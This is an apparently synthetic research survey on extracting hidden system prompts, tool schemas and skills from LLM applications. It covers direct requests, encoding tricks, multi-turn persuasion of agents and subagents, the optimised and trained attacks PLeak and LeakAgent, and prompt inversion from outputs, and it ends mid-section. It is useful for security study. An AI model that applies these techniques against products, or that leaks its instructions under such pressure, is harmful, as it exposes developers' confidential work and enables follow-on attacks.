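# Extracting hidden prompts and tool descriptions from LLM applications when the attacker knows little

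## What an LLM application hides and what an outsider can know

A large language model (LLM) continues the text it receives. An LLM application, such as a customer-service bot or a legal research service, is a product that combines an LLM with instructions, and often tools, written by the product's developer. Users see their own question and the reply, but the model receives the question along with far more text, most of which comes from the developer.

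The best-known hidden text in an LLM application is the system prompt, the developer's instructions, which the application places before the user's message and normally does not show. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* calls it the "developer prompt". An agent is an LLM application whose model chooses and calls tools over several steps, and its hidden text also includes a description of those tools. An extraction attack is an attempt to recover hidden content by sending messages through the application's own interface and studying the replies.

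### What the model receives

Suppose a company sells a research assistant to small law firms. Its two tools, `legal_case_search` for finding court decisions and `statute_search` for finding the text of laws, come from an example in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A user types one line asking for earlier cases about Acme's tax dispute. Before the model responds, the application builds a much longer document around that line.

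Much of the document consists of the system prompt and the tool schemas. A tool schema is a tool's name, description and parameters, as the application gives them to the model. The description tells the model what the tool does and when to use it. Developers write the schemas in a separate field of their request, but the API then combines them with the system prompt. According to *Define tools*, Anthropic's API builds a single system prompt from a fixed opening, formatting rules, the tool definitions, the developer's own prompt and some tool settings, in that order. OpenAI's *Function calling* similarly says that the API injects the definitions into the system message and that the developer pays for them as input. The model therefore receives the instructions and schemas as one text, so an attack that extracts the instructions has a fair chance of extracting the schemas too.

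The model's provider may also add text. In *46 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API in August 2025. The model gave the right date, though he hadn't supplied it. It did so again, in French, after he added a system prompt telling it to speak French. He concluded that the model probably had a hidden prompt besides his. If so, even an application's developer does not know everything its model receives.

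Some hidden text enters the model's context only when a task calls for it. A skill is a packaged set of instructions and resources that an agent loads on demand. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the agent puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt at startup. It reads the main file, SKILL.md, when the model judges the skill relevant, and opens any further files after that. OpenAI similarly lets developers hold back rarely used tool schemas until the model searches for them. The hidden text that an attacker can extract therefore changes with the conversation. If our user had asked about a parking fine, the agent would not have loaded the instructions in a skill for writing tax memos, so the model could not have recited them.

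The conversation and the tool results come next. To search, the model emits a structured request, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, and ordinary code runs the search and returns the result. For the Acme question, Zang and colleagues have the agent call `legal_case_search` with the query "Acme's tax dispute" and a limit of five cases, then `statute_search` with a query and the jurisdiction "federal", before answering. At that point the model's context contains the system prompt, two schemas, perhaps a skill, the user's question, two tool calls and their results, but the user sees only a few paragraphs about Acme.

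System prompts vary widely in length. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 150 of them into five levels by what they contain: a role, output formats, tool use, reasoning steps, and safety rules. A prompt with only a role takes about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An agent's prompt takes about 500, or about 600 with defences against extraction. Prompts in the top level, which were gathered from commercial services and public collections of leaked prompts, run to 4,000 tokens and more. GPT-4o wrote the prompts in the lower levels, so results on those shorter prompts may not carry over to real products.

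### The same product from inside and outside

Here is the legal assistant's hidden text beside its page in an app store.

| | Text in the model's context | Text in the public listing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "You assist lawyers at small firms. Cover US law only. Cite a case or a section for every claim. Never estimate the odds of winning. If the user names a company, search cases before statutes." | "Legal research in plain English, with citations." |
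| Case tool | `legal_case_search`: "Finds court decisions by company, statute or issue. Returns at most 20 cases and leaves out unpublished decisions." Parameters: `query`, `top_k` | "Search millions of court decisions." |
| Statute tool | `statute_search`: "Finds sections of federal and state codes. Use it for the wording of a law, not for how courts apply it." Parameters: `query`, `jurisdiction` | "Look up federal and state law." |
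| Skill | `tax-memo`: "Drafts a memo on a tax dispute." Once loaded: an eight-step procedure and a checklist | "Draft memos in minutes." |

The listing shows that the product searches cases and statutes. It omits the details that only the model needs: the tool names, the parameters, the cap of 20 cases, the rule about which search goes first and the ban on estimating odds. Anthropic advises developers to write at least three or four sentences for each tool, covering when not to use it, what each parameter does and what the tool will not return. Store listings tend to resemble the one-line description that its guide gives as a bad example, "Gets the stock price for a ticker."

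Public documentation includes the store listings, help pages, registries and advertised capabilities that anyone can read. Some of it is much more detailed than advertising. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, a client can request a server's list of tools and receive their names, descriptions and parameters. If our company had rented its statute search from a public server of this kind, an outsider could fetch the schema without messaging the legal assistant. The copy might not be exact, because a server may return different tools to clients with different permissions, and an application that combines several servers may rename tools to avoid clashes. Skills are also shared publicly. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 90,368 skills on the site skills.sh at the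 end of March 2026.

A few developers publish their prompts. Anthropic does so for Claude's consumer apps, so Claude is a useful case for comparing public text with what the model receives. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, notes that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions. He asked the model for them and got a list of 23 named tools. Five months later, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published prompt for a newer model, Fable 5.1, no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations, yet the model could explain the rules for using it. According to the model, blocks of text about tools and features follow the core prompt, depending on what the user has switched on. This explanation fits the missing rules, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it against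 the original.

### What the attacker knows beforehand

Nearly all research on extraction assumes black-box access, in which the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights, its probabilities, the logs or the hidden text. Ordinary customers have this access, but they can differ greatly in attacker knowledge, meaning what they know about the application before the first query. This knowledge can be ordered into levels, from least to most.

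| Known before the first query | For someone after the case-search tool |
|---|---|
| Chat access only | A text box accepts messages |
| The target's general function | The product searches court decisions |
| Descriptions of the other tools | It also looks up statutes |
| Full schemas | `legal_case_search` takes `query` and `top_k`, and returns at most 20 cases |
| The exact text | Every word of the prompt, the schemas and the skill |

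Zang and colleagues test two attackers who know different amounts. Both know roughly what the target tool does, from public information, but not its name or parameters. The first also has rough descriptions of the other tools. The second attacker lacks these and invents substitute descriptions, called shadow tools. The other tools matter because the model picks a tool by comparing descriptions. For example, if the attacker is targeting a court decision tool, a question that could also suit the statute tool may go to the wrong one.

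The ladder is a simplification. An attacker can have full schemas from a public server and still know nothing about the system prompt. The ladder also leaves out general knowledge about hidden prompts. For example, Li and colleagues start their attack from a template of what system prompts usually contain, which takes little effort to write and applies to almost any agent.

The top level of knowledge, already having the full hidden text, is the experimenter's position, because scoring a recovered prompt requires the original. Most of the numbers in this field therefore come from applications that researchers built themselves or from prompts and skills they already held. An outsider who gets a convincing system prompt out of a live commercial product often cannot tell whether it is the real one.

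### What the attacker sees during the attack

An attacker's prior knowledge is separate from what the attacker observes during the attack. Li and colleagues write the observation as y = f(LLM(x | θ)), where x is the user's message, θ is the system prompt, and f is whatever the application does to the model's output before the user sees it. In a plain chatbot f does nothing and the user gets the full text, but in many agents f removes most of it.

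If the interface displays every step, asking the Acme question once reveals that a tool called `legal_case_search` exists and takes a query and a number. The attacker is then most of the way up the ladder without having attacked anything. If the interface shows only final answers, the attacker sees some paragraphs that cite two cases and a section of the tax code, and has to guess which tools ran. If the assistant works by operating a web browser, the attacker might see only the pages it opens, the buttons it clicks and the text it types into forms, so any leak has to come through those actions.

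To measure how hiding intermediate output affects extraction, Li and colleagues had a model write its reasoning, tool calls and final answer in marked sections, then used a script to delete everything except the answer. A standard extraction attack did worse under this restriction, most clearly on sentence-level similarity of meaning. They tested only one older attack, so it is unclear how much the filter would weaken a better one.

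### Three targets

An attacker may want the system prompt, the tool schemas, or the data behind a tool, and getting one does not give them the others. The system prompt is a single document that the model receives with every message. The schemas are a list, so an attacker can recover some and miss others, and parts of them may already be public. A skill's instructions are like a system prompt, but the agent loads them later.

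The court decisions behind the tool are stored in a database, and the model receives only the few that a search returns. To copy the collection, an attacker must ask many questions within a query budget (the number of messages the attacker may send) and piece the records together from the answers. Zang and colleagues describe two obstacles. One is the wrong-tool problem, and the other is that the model shortens questions when it fills in a tool's parameters. A careful paragraph about Acme's transfer pricing may reach the database as "tax dispute", and so may the next ten paragraphs, all returning the same five cases. Recovering the schema of `legal_case_search` word for word doesn't give an attacker any court decisions, and an attacker who rebuilds half the database through ordinary questions may never learn the tool's name.

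People also extract this text for different reasons. Some want to copy it. Claw Mart, a marketplace for skills, claims more than 2,000 listings and over $100,000 in earnings for their creators, and Wang and colleagues note that a stolen skill costs almost nothing to resell. Others are planning a further attack, since knowing an agent's rules and tools lets them write malicious instructions that fit. Li and colleagues separately measure how much a stolen prompt helps, by subtracting the success rate of a follow-up attack without the prompt from the rate with it. Still others want to know what a product is doing. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, reads the prompts as an unofficial manual, and an auditor might read them for rules that the company does not advertise. People disagree about whether developers should treat this text as a secret at all.

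### How to score a recovery

Fidelity is how closely recovered text matches the original in wording, meaning or structure. For example, if the hidden text is "Returns at most 20 cases and leaves out unpublished decisions" and the attacker recovers "Returns up to 20 cases and omits unpublished decisions", the recovered text matches the original in meaning but not in exact wording.

This attempt scores 0 on exact match. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, a response scores 1 if it contains the whole hidden text, ignoring capitals and spacing, and 0 otherwise. Extra text around a perfect copy doesn't affect the score, but changing a single word in the copy reduces it to 0.

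ROUGE-L gives partial credit for wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Here the sequence is "Returns 20 cases and unpublished decisions", which is six of the attacker's nine words (precision 0.67) and six of the original's ten (recall 0.60). ROUGE-L is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the texts. In this example it is 12/19, or 0.63.

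Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that related texts get lists pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more. Our two sentences should score high because they mean the same thing. Li and colleagues show that a sentence with the opposite meaning can also score high, so high scores need careful interpretation.

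Coverage is the share of the hidden items that the attacker recovers. Getting one of the assistant's two tool schemas is 50% coverage, and getting 150 decisions out of a database of 200 is 75%. Fidelity can be high even when coverage is low, because Zang and colleagues average fidelity over the records the attacker produced, not over all the records that exist. An attacker who recovers one decision out of 200 perfectly would have 100% fidelity and 0.5% coverage. To account for such cases, they add a combined score that pairs each recovered record with at most one original, adds up the quality of the pairs, doubles the sum, and divides by the number of originals plus the number of recovered records. In this example, the combined score is 2/201, about 1%.

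Similarity of behaviour measures how closely a model running the recovered prompt behaves like one running the original, regardless of wording. Li and colleagues give both models the same ordinary questions and compare their answers. For agents, they also count how many of the original's actions the copy repeats. If the real legal assistant handles the Acme question by searching cases and then statutes, and the copy searches only cases, the copy has repeated one of the two actions. A competitor who wants a working clone would care more about this number than about ROUGE-L.

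## Getting the application to recite its instructions

The most direct extraction attack is to ask the application for its instructions. The attacker needs only chat access, because the same request can be sent to a legal assistant or a travel planner. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, sent such requests to 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They took the requests from collections that security enthusiasts share openly, and sent each one ten times. By their count, 1,064 applications (89%) leaked their system prompts, and at least 81% leaked on every platform. About 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included an instruction not to reveal them.

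### Why a model can disclose its prompt

The model behind our legal assistant reads the company's instructions and the user's question as one text. It has to read the instructions to follow them, so it can also copy them. Many models receive special markers that show where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins, but the markers don't prevent copying. GPT-4 and the Llama 2 chat models have these markers, and *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) still recovered at least 90% of the tokens in 86% of its test prompts from GPT-4, and in 87% to 95% of them from three sizes of Llama 2.

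Whether the model copies its prompt depends on its training. Developers train models to do what users ask, but also to refuse some requests. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two explanations that earlier researchers gave for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to break its rules. The first is that objectives compete, because the training to be helpful conflicts with the rule to keep the prompt secret. The second is that refusals generalise badly, so a model that has learned to refuse a request in its usual form may grant the same request in an unusual form.

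Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, tested how well refusals generalise. They wrote 80 system instructions containing invented secrets and kept the 46 that models consistently refused to disclose when asked directly. They then asked seven models for the same text in another form, such as a configuration file, a system log or a cipher. With one common configuration format, between 50% and 96% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. With Morse code, at most 20% did. The difference suggests that the models treated the configuration file as an ordinary formatting job, while ciphers were harder for them to produce or less natural as a task. Most of the seven models are small or old, including GPT-3.5-turbo and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and any leaked fragment or paraphrase counted as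 a success, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an attacker could extract a whole prompt from a current flagship model.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. To produce each token, a model gives every earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights, called attention, that sum to 1. They compared the average weight on the tokens of a secrecy instruction (A_def) with the average weight on the tokens of the attack (A_adv):

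DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

If the averages are 0.002 and 0.006, the ratio is 0.25. Successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, starting with the first token of the reply. The attack's tokens had only a slight advantage in the raw scores, but the exponential conversion to weights increased it sharply. This is a correlation in three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The lost attention may have caused the models to comply, or it may only have accompanied compliance.

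### From handwritten requests to trained attackers

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) was an early demonstration of how much the phrasing of a request matters. In attacks on 35 application prompts running on GPT-3, a plain request to print the prompt succeeded 2.9% of the time. Disguising the request as a spelling check raised the rate to 12.1%, and a small change to the disguised wording raised it to 23.6%, about eight times the rate of the plain request.

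Zhang and colleagues wrote five requests and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, rather than relying on one good phrasing. Sending all 105 to recover one prompt costs less than a dollar on GPT-4, but they had so many prompts to attack that they used only the 15 most effective requests on that model. Across 11 models, they recovered nearly all of the text of 68% to 95% of prompts. They also had some success with commercial products. Bing Chat did not reveal its prompt in English, probably because a filter blocked replies containing it, but it produced the prompt in Japanese, which they translated back.

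In *PLeak* (2024), Hui, Yuan and colleagues used a computer to search for a query that would extract the system prompt. They gave sample system prompts to a shadow model that they controlled. Because they knew those prompts, they could calculate how likely a query was to make the model output them, and then alter the query to raise that likelihood. They sent the finished query to the real application. This attack still requires no facts about the target, but it works only to the extent that the target resembles the shadow model.

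Raccoon, a later benchmark that Wang, Yang, Xie and Dhingra published in 2024, collects handwritten attack templates so that researchers can run the same set against many applications. LeakAgent, by Nie, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, which writes a query, receives a reward according to how much leaks, and adjusts. Zheng and colleagues object that LeakAgent's training covered only 87 prompts, none of them defended.

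Attackers have also moved from single messages to conversations. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which several rounds of messages raised the average success rate from 17.7% to 86.2%. The survey links the increase to sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user.

The figures of 23.6% in 2022 and 89% in 2026 don't establish a trend, because each team chose its own targets and definition of success. General attack benchmarks don't help much with the comparison. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) audited three of the main ones and found that they test information theft only through instructions planted in outside content, never through a direct request. The closest to a fair comparison is a test by Zheng and colleagues, who ran several methods against one known prompt of 1,168 tokens, with three attempts each.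 The scores are embedding similarities to the real text.

| Method | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLeak* | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Raccoon | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| JustAsk | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Raccoon's fixed templates did far better than JustAsk on two of the four models, tied on a third and did slightly worse on GPT-4o. On this evidence, a good list of old requests is still a strong attack when the target is lightly guarded. Zheng and colleagues correctly emphasise that the score of JustAsk, their own method, falls least between the easiest model and the hardest.

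### How JustAsk picks its next attempt

JustAsk began with an experiment on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which hands some of its work to helper agents called subagents. Zheng and colleagues asked the main agent for its system prompt and got it. The subagents refused to disclose theirs until the researchers told the main agent to try persuading them. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

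The full method uses a coding agent as the attacker and gives it 28 strategies. Fourteen are single messages, such as a request for an unusual format, a claim of authority, an offer to trade information, or a question that invites the model to reflect on its own guidelines. The other fourteen are plans for whole conversations, such as starting with small questions and working up to large ones, or getting help with an unrelated task first. The researchers wrote the strategies by hand, and the list never changes. They call the method "self-evolving", which refers only to how the agent learns which strategies to use on a given target.

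Each round has four steps. The agent ranks the strategies, writes a message or a series of messages based on one of them, judges the reply, and updates its record of what has worked. It gets 20 attempts per model. The ranking uses a formula called the upper confidence bound, which comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the success rate of strategy s so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the number of attempts across all strategies. The second term is a bonus for strategies the agent has tried few times, and c sets its size. Zheng and colleagues use c = √2. Suppose an agent has three strategies and has made ten attempts.

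| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invite reflection | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Ask for an unusual format | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Claim authority | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The bonus for claiming authority is √2 × √(2.303 / 1), or 2.15, so the agent tries that next even though it has never worked. If claiming authority fails again, its score drops to 1.55, and the unusual format then has the highest score, 1.60.

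With 28 strategies and 20 attempts, though, the formula has little room to work. The agent can't try everything once, and for an untried strategy the bonus involves dividing by zero, a case that the published procedure doesn't handle. That procedure also stops at the first success. If the agent follows it exactly, every success rate is zero for as long as the search lasts, and the formula just picks whichever strategy the agent has used least. (The logs suggest looser practice: the agent made ten attempts on Microsoft's Phi-4, although the second had already succeeded.)

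Tests against a known prompt on Claude Sonnet 4 show more clearly what JustAsk gains by selecting its strategies. With three attempts, an agent that asked plainly reached a similarity of 0.80 and JustAsk reached 0.76. With five, JustAsk rose to 0.87, while plain asking stayed at 0.80 and choosing strategies at random reached 0.76. Random choice needed ten attempts to reach 0.87, and by then JustAsk had reached 0.89. So selecting strategies saved a few attempts on this model, provided the attacker could make more than three.

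Zheng and colleagues then ran JustAsk on 41 commercially available models using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one API.

| Type of model | Models | Average turns needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, available only through an API | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open-weight (anyone can download the model) | 23 | 2.4 |
| Versions modified by outside developers | 6 | 1.3 |

One message inviting the model to reflect on its guidelines was enough for 33 of the 41 models. The other eight needed a conversation, and GPT-5.2-codex took eleven turns. About 85% of the models gave an acceptable answer on the first attempt, before the agent had any record to learn from. The reported success rate of 100% depends entirely on how the researchers decided which answers to accept.

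### Judging a result without the original

Attackers can't look up the original prompt, so most of them check whether the answers to different requests agree. If ten differently worded requests to our legal assistant all return the rule about citing a case for every claim, the model probably didn't make the rule up.

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a confidence estimate. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions of prompts they already had. Given one extraction alongside the others from the same target, the small model predicts what share of the real prompt that extraction contains. The attacker repeats this with the other extractions in different orders, averages the predictions, and keeps the extraction with the highest average. Guesses with an estimated confidence of at least 90% were correct more than 90% of the time on most of the models tested, and about 80%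 of the time on the weakest, Alpaca-7B. An attacker can therefore discard most of the bad guesses without seeing the original. But every target had a hidden prompt, so the test didn't measure how often a prompt invented by a model that has none would receive a high confidence estimate.

Yang and colleagues used a simpler rule to identify leaks in their 1,200 applications. They asked the developer for confirmation when they could. Otherwise, they required the same content in at least seven of ten replies to the same request, and then two researchers had to agree that it was a leak. The platforms they studied are designed for building applications on system prompts, so there was usually a prompt to find, but a stable reply could still omit or reword parts of it.

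JustAsk uses embeddings to measure how similar the extracted answers are. It compares answers from the same strategy used twice (self-consistency) and answers from different strategies (cross-skill consistency), and accepts the result if the two similarities average at least 0.7. StepFun's model Step3 scored 0.85 for self-consistency and 0.69 for cross-skill consistency, so it passed with an average of 0.77. Five models passed this way with cross-skill consistency below 0.7. The researchers chose the threshold after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts. The success rate would have been 90% with a threshold of 0.75, 73% with 0.80, and 46% with 0.85.

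### What 100% success means

The 100% means that all 41 models described themselves fairly consistently. For most of them, nobody has compared the description with a real prompt, and it isn't clear that one existed.

A developer who uses a model through an API normally supplies the system prompt. If the developer sends none, the model may have no hidden text. The provider might add some, as Willison suspected when GPT-5 could give the date. Some of the 41 models surely had hidden text. Grok, for example, returned text that matches a prompt published by its maker, xAI. For the rest, Zheng and colleagues don't establish that a prompt existed. The doubt is greatest for the open-weight models, which a hosting company can run without adding instructions.

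A model without a prompt can still answer a question about its guidelines, because training has taught it to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their scoring with two answers in which an assistant names its maker and says that it values helpfulness, safety and honesty and declines harmful requests. The two answers have a similarity of 0.89 and count as a successful extraction, but almost any modern chatbot could have produced both from training alone.

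Their grading of the results supports the same conclusion. They class 2% of the extractions as verbatim (all from Grok), 29% as detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% as weak, meaning a basic identity and generic guidelines. Claude Opus 4.5 shared its principles but denied having a verbatim document. An honest model with no system prompt would give that answer, but so might a model concealing one. After eleven turns, GPT-5.2-codex produced a template presented as a fictional example. The researchers read it as a copy of the real prompt's structure, but the model could just as well have invented it.

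A model can give the same false answer repeatedly. The 41 models provide a good test of this because their makers are publicly known, and eleven of them named the wrong company. Step3 named DeepSeek under three strategies, OpenAI under one, and its actual maker, StepFun, under one, and it still passed the threshold. Six of the eleven never gave the right answer. Zheng and colleagues blame training data that contains the output of other companies' models, which seems likely. Agreement between repeated attempts on a single model rules out random invention, but the attempts aren't independent. They all draw on the same training, so a falsehood the model learned there can recur.

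A valuable control would be to run JustAsk on open-weight models with an empty system prompt and count how many pass at 0.7. If most did, we would learn almost nothing about hidden prompts from the 100%. I expect many would pass, because most of the accepted answers are so generic, but Zheng and colleagues report no such run.

### Comparisons with real text

Some extracted prompts can be compared with the original. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, and outsiders have taken its software package apart and published the prompts inside it. Zheng and colleagues compared their extraction of the prompt for one subagent, Explore, with this published text and got a similarity of 0.94. The wording differs, but both versions confine the subagent to reading files and forbid it to create, modify or delete them. An answer based on general training would be unlikely to contain such specific restrictions,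 so this is strong evidence that a model can disclose the substance of a real hidden prompt. But Claude Code was already known to have a hidden prompt, so the result doesn't show that the prompts extracted from the 41 models reached through the API are real. Only one of those models, Grok 4.1 Fast, had an official text to check against, and its extraction scored 0.89.

Two other coding agents have public source code. With up to 15 attempts, JustAsk reached 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI. Raccoon's templates scored 0.92 on Gemini CLI and 0.59 on Codex CLI.

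Zhang and colleagues had a harder case with Claude 3 Sonnet, whose prompt an Anthropic employee had posted online. They asked the model for its prompt in several languages and translated the replies back. The translations closely matched one another and mostly matched the posted text, but they all lacked the same three sentences, about controversial views and stereotyping, and had the same extra sentence, about being unable to open links. The posted version dated from 4 March 2024 and the extraction from 13 March. Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic may have changed the prompt in between, but the model might also have skipped the same sentences each time, and an outsider can't tell which happened.

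In controlled tests, Zheng and colleagues also gave four models known system prompts and attacked them. Without any defence the average similarity was 0.72, and a brief request for secrecy hardly lowered it. These scores may be inflated, because the researchers built the "known" prompts from what the same models had said about themselves in the earlier attacks. A model that ignored its prompt and described itself again would score well. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the real text as a conversation goes on. They take this as support for using consistency when the original is missing, but it supports that only for targets that have a prompt.

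## Reconstructing instructions from the application's answers

An application that refuses to recite its system prompt still follows it, so its ordinary answers reflect its instructions. If a user asks our legal assistant about Acme's chances in court, it declines to estimate them. If the user asks about Canadian law, it explains that it covers only the United States. After a few dozen such answers, an attacker could write a system prompt that would have produced them. Prompt inversion means inferring a hidden prompt from the application's answers without getting it to recite the prompt.

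*PTP* (2026) trains a model to predict text backwards, from a response to its prompt. It defines success as finding any prompt that leads the target model to the observed response. "Cite a case or a section for every claim" and "Never make a claim without a legal source" could both lead to the same paragraph about Acme, so an attacker can solve the inversion problem without recovering the developer's text.

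The number of outputs an attacker can collect also matters. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes between attackers who see a single output of a hidden prompt and attackers who can query an application repeatedly and collect many. Attackers who want a system prompt can usually query repeatedly. Their questions can also look like any other customer's, so a filter for suspicious requests won't catch them.

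### Inversion from token probabilities

The first inversion attacks needed the probability that a model gives every token in its vocabulary before it picks the next one, which is much more information than the text alone. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed that these probabilities retain information about words much earlier in the text. They replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages. The probabilities still differed slightly many words later, mostly for very unlikely tokens.

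They then trained a small language model, called an inverter, to turn the probabilities back into the prompt. They cut the list of log-probabilities, one for each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, into 42 pieces, fed the pieces to the inverter as if they were words, and trained it on about two million instructions. The inverter recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word from the base model and 23% from the chat version. These prompts were short, at most 64 tokens. When the inverter made a mistake, it typically got the structure right but the names wrong. For example, it reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as the same kind of question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

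Applications don't show users 32,000 probabilities, but some APIs have let developers work them out through a setting called logit bias, which raises a chosen token's score. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.5 and another has 0.001, the second overtakes the first once its bias exceeds ln(0.5/0.001), or 6.2, so finding that threshold reveals the hidden probability. An attacker has to repeat the search for every token, because the inverter did badly unless it had nearly the whole list. When Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on a single text output, it recovered no prompts exactly.

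*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of probabilities an attacker must read. A model computes its token scores by multiplying an internal vector by a fixed matrix. The vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary, so a few thousand probabilities contain all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker needs about 4,600 values instead of 100,277. Because each point in the answer requires fewer values, the attack reads probabilities at up to 64 successive points. This helps because some words of a prompt affect only later parts of the reply. Exact recovery of prompts from Llama 2 Chat rose to 51%.

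The same inverter was much worse at reconstructing system prompts. Its BLEU score, which measures the overlap in short word sequences between two texts from 0 to 100, was 79 on ordinary instructions but 8 on a set of role-playing system prompts and 11 on prompts from the GPT Store. Further training on 50 store prompts raised the GPT Store score to 16. The inverter also transferred poorly to models it hadn't trained on, and a provider can block the attack by removing logit bias. An attacker with only black-box access can't use this attack.

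### Inversion from text

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, made inversion work on text by collecting more outputs. Their attack, output2prompt, asks an application four innocuous questions: what it is, what users might ask it, when it is useful, and how it differs from ChatGPT. Each reply lists 16 items, which gives 64 short outputs. The inverter encodes each output separately, then writes a prompt using all 64 encodings. Encoding n outputs of l tokens separately needs memory proportional to nl² instead of n²l², which is 64 times less here. Training took four hours on one graphics card.

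To get enough training data, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write system prompts for real GPT Store applications from their names and descriptions. On unseen prompts made the same way, the inverter's reconstructions had an embedding similarity of 98 to the originals (on a scale where 100 is identical) and a BLEU score of 37. On 29 real store prompts, the scores were 90 and 6. The inverter probably did well on the synthetic prompts partly because it had learned how GPT-3.5 writes system prompts.

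The inverter also wrote about 200 tokens however long the original was, averaging 204 when the originals averaged 433. BLEU fell to 14, but embedding similarity stayed at 97, because a summary is still about the same subject. The method's typical failure is to omit exact examples and any rule that the four questions don't trigger. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a prompt for a historian who becomes a futurist when the user types a certain keyword. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword recovers only the historian. Our legal assistant's rule to search cases before statutes when the user names a company might likewise never show up in a general description of the product.

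Later attacks used an existing LLM to infer the prompt. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needs five outputs and no training. *PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs as little as one example of an input and its output, which marketplaces that sell prompts often display. The attacker also has to know the prompt's category, such as advertising copy. A peer-reviewed version appeared at USENIX Security in 2025.

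PRSA starts with public prompts in the same category as the target. An LLM guesses each prompt from an example, the attacker runs the guess, and the LLM notes how the new output differs from the real one in style, logic and structure. The LLM then uses these notes to guess the target prompt. A second step removes words that belong to the example and not to the prompt. If the sample advertisement is for running shoes, a reconstructed prompt that still mentions "shoes" won't work for other products. Against GPT Store applications with instructions to protect their prompts, PRSA succeeded up to 48% of the time with a single query, compared with 8% for direct attacks. A reconstructed prompt counted as a success if it did the same job, even if its wording differed. With too little information, the method can end up describing the example it was given. In a later test by Li and colleagues, it produced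 a template full of blanks.

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, doubted that earlier tests resembled real use. Prompts that people share online averaged 77 words, while the averages in three common research datasets ranged from 7 to 23. Existing attacks did poorly on the longer prompts. Their attack, T-GPS, has an LLM draft a prompt from one output, then runs the draft on the model that produced that output. The LLM critiques the differences between the two outputs and revises the draft. They call the written critique a "text gradient", by analogy with the gradients used in numerical optimisation.

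T-GPS raised the similarity between recovered and original prompts from 0.207 to 0.253 on METEOR, a word-overlap score that also counts related words. The similarity between their outputs rose more, from 0.323 to 0.440. The attack is better at reproducing the answer than at finding the instructions, and it typically fails by copying details from the answer into the recovered prompt. An attacker who sees one answer about Acme can't tell whether the developer or the user mentioned Acme. Running a guessed prompt and comparing outputs usefully adds to the consistency checks described earlier, but it can't show where such a detail came from.

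### Longer prompts and hidden steps

An agent's prompt is far longer than 77 words, and users often can't see its reasoning or tool calls. Li and colleagues ran two pilot studies to measure how much the longer prompt and the hidden steps each hurt an attack. Both studies used the same simple attack, which asks for the instructions directly.

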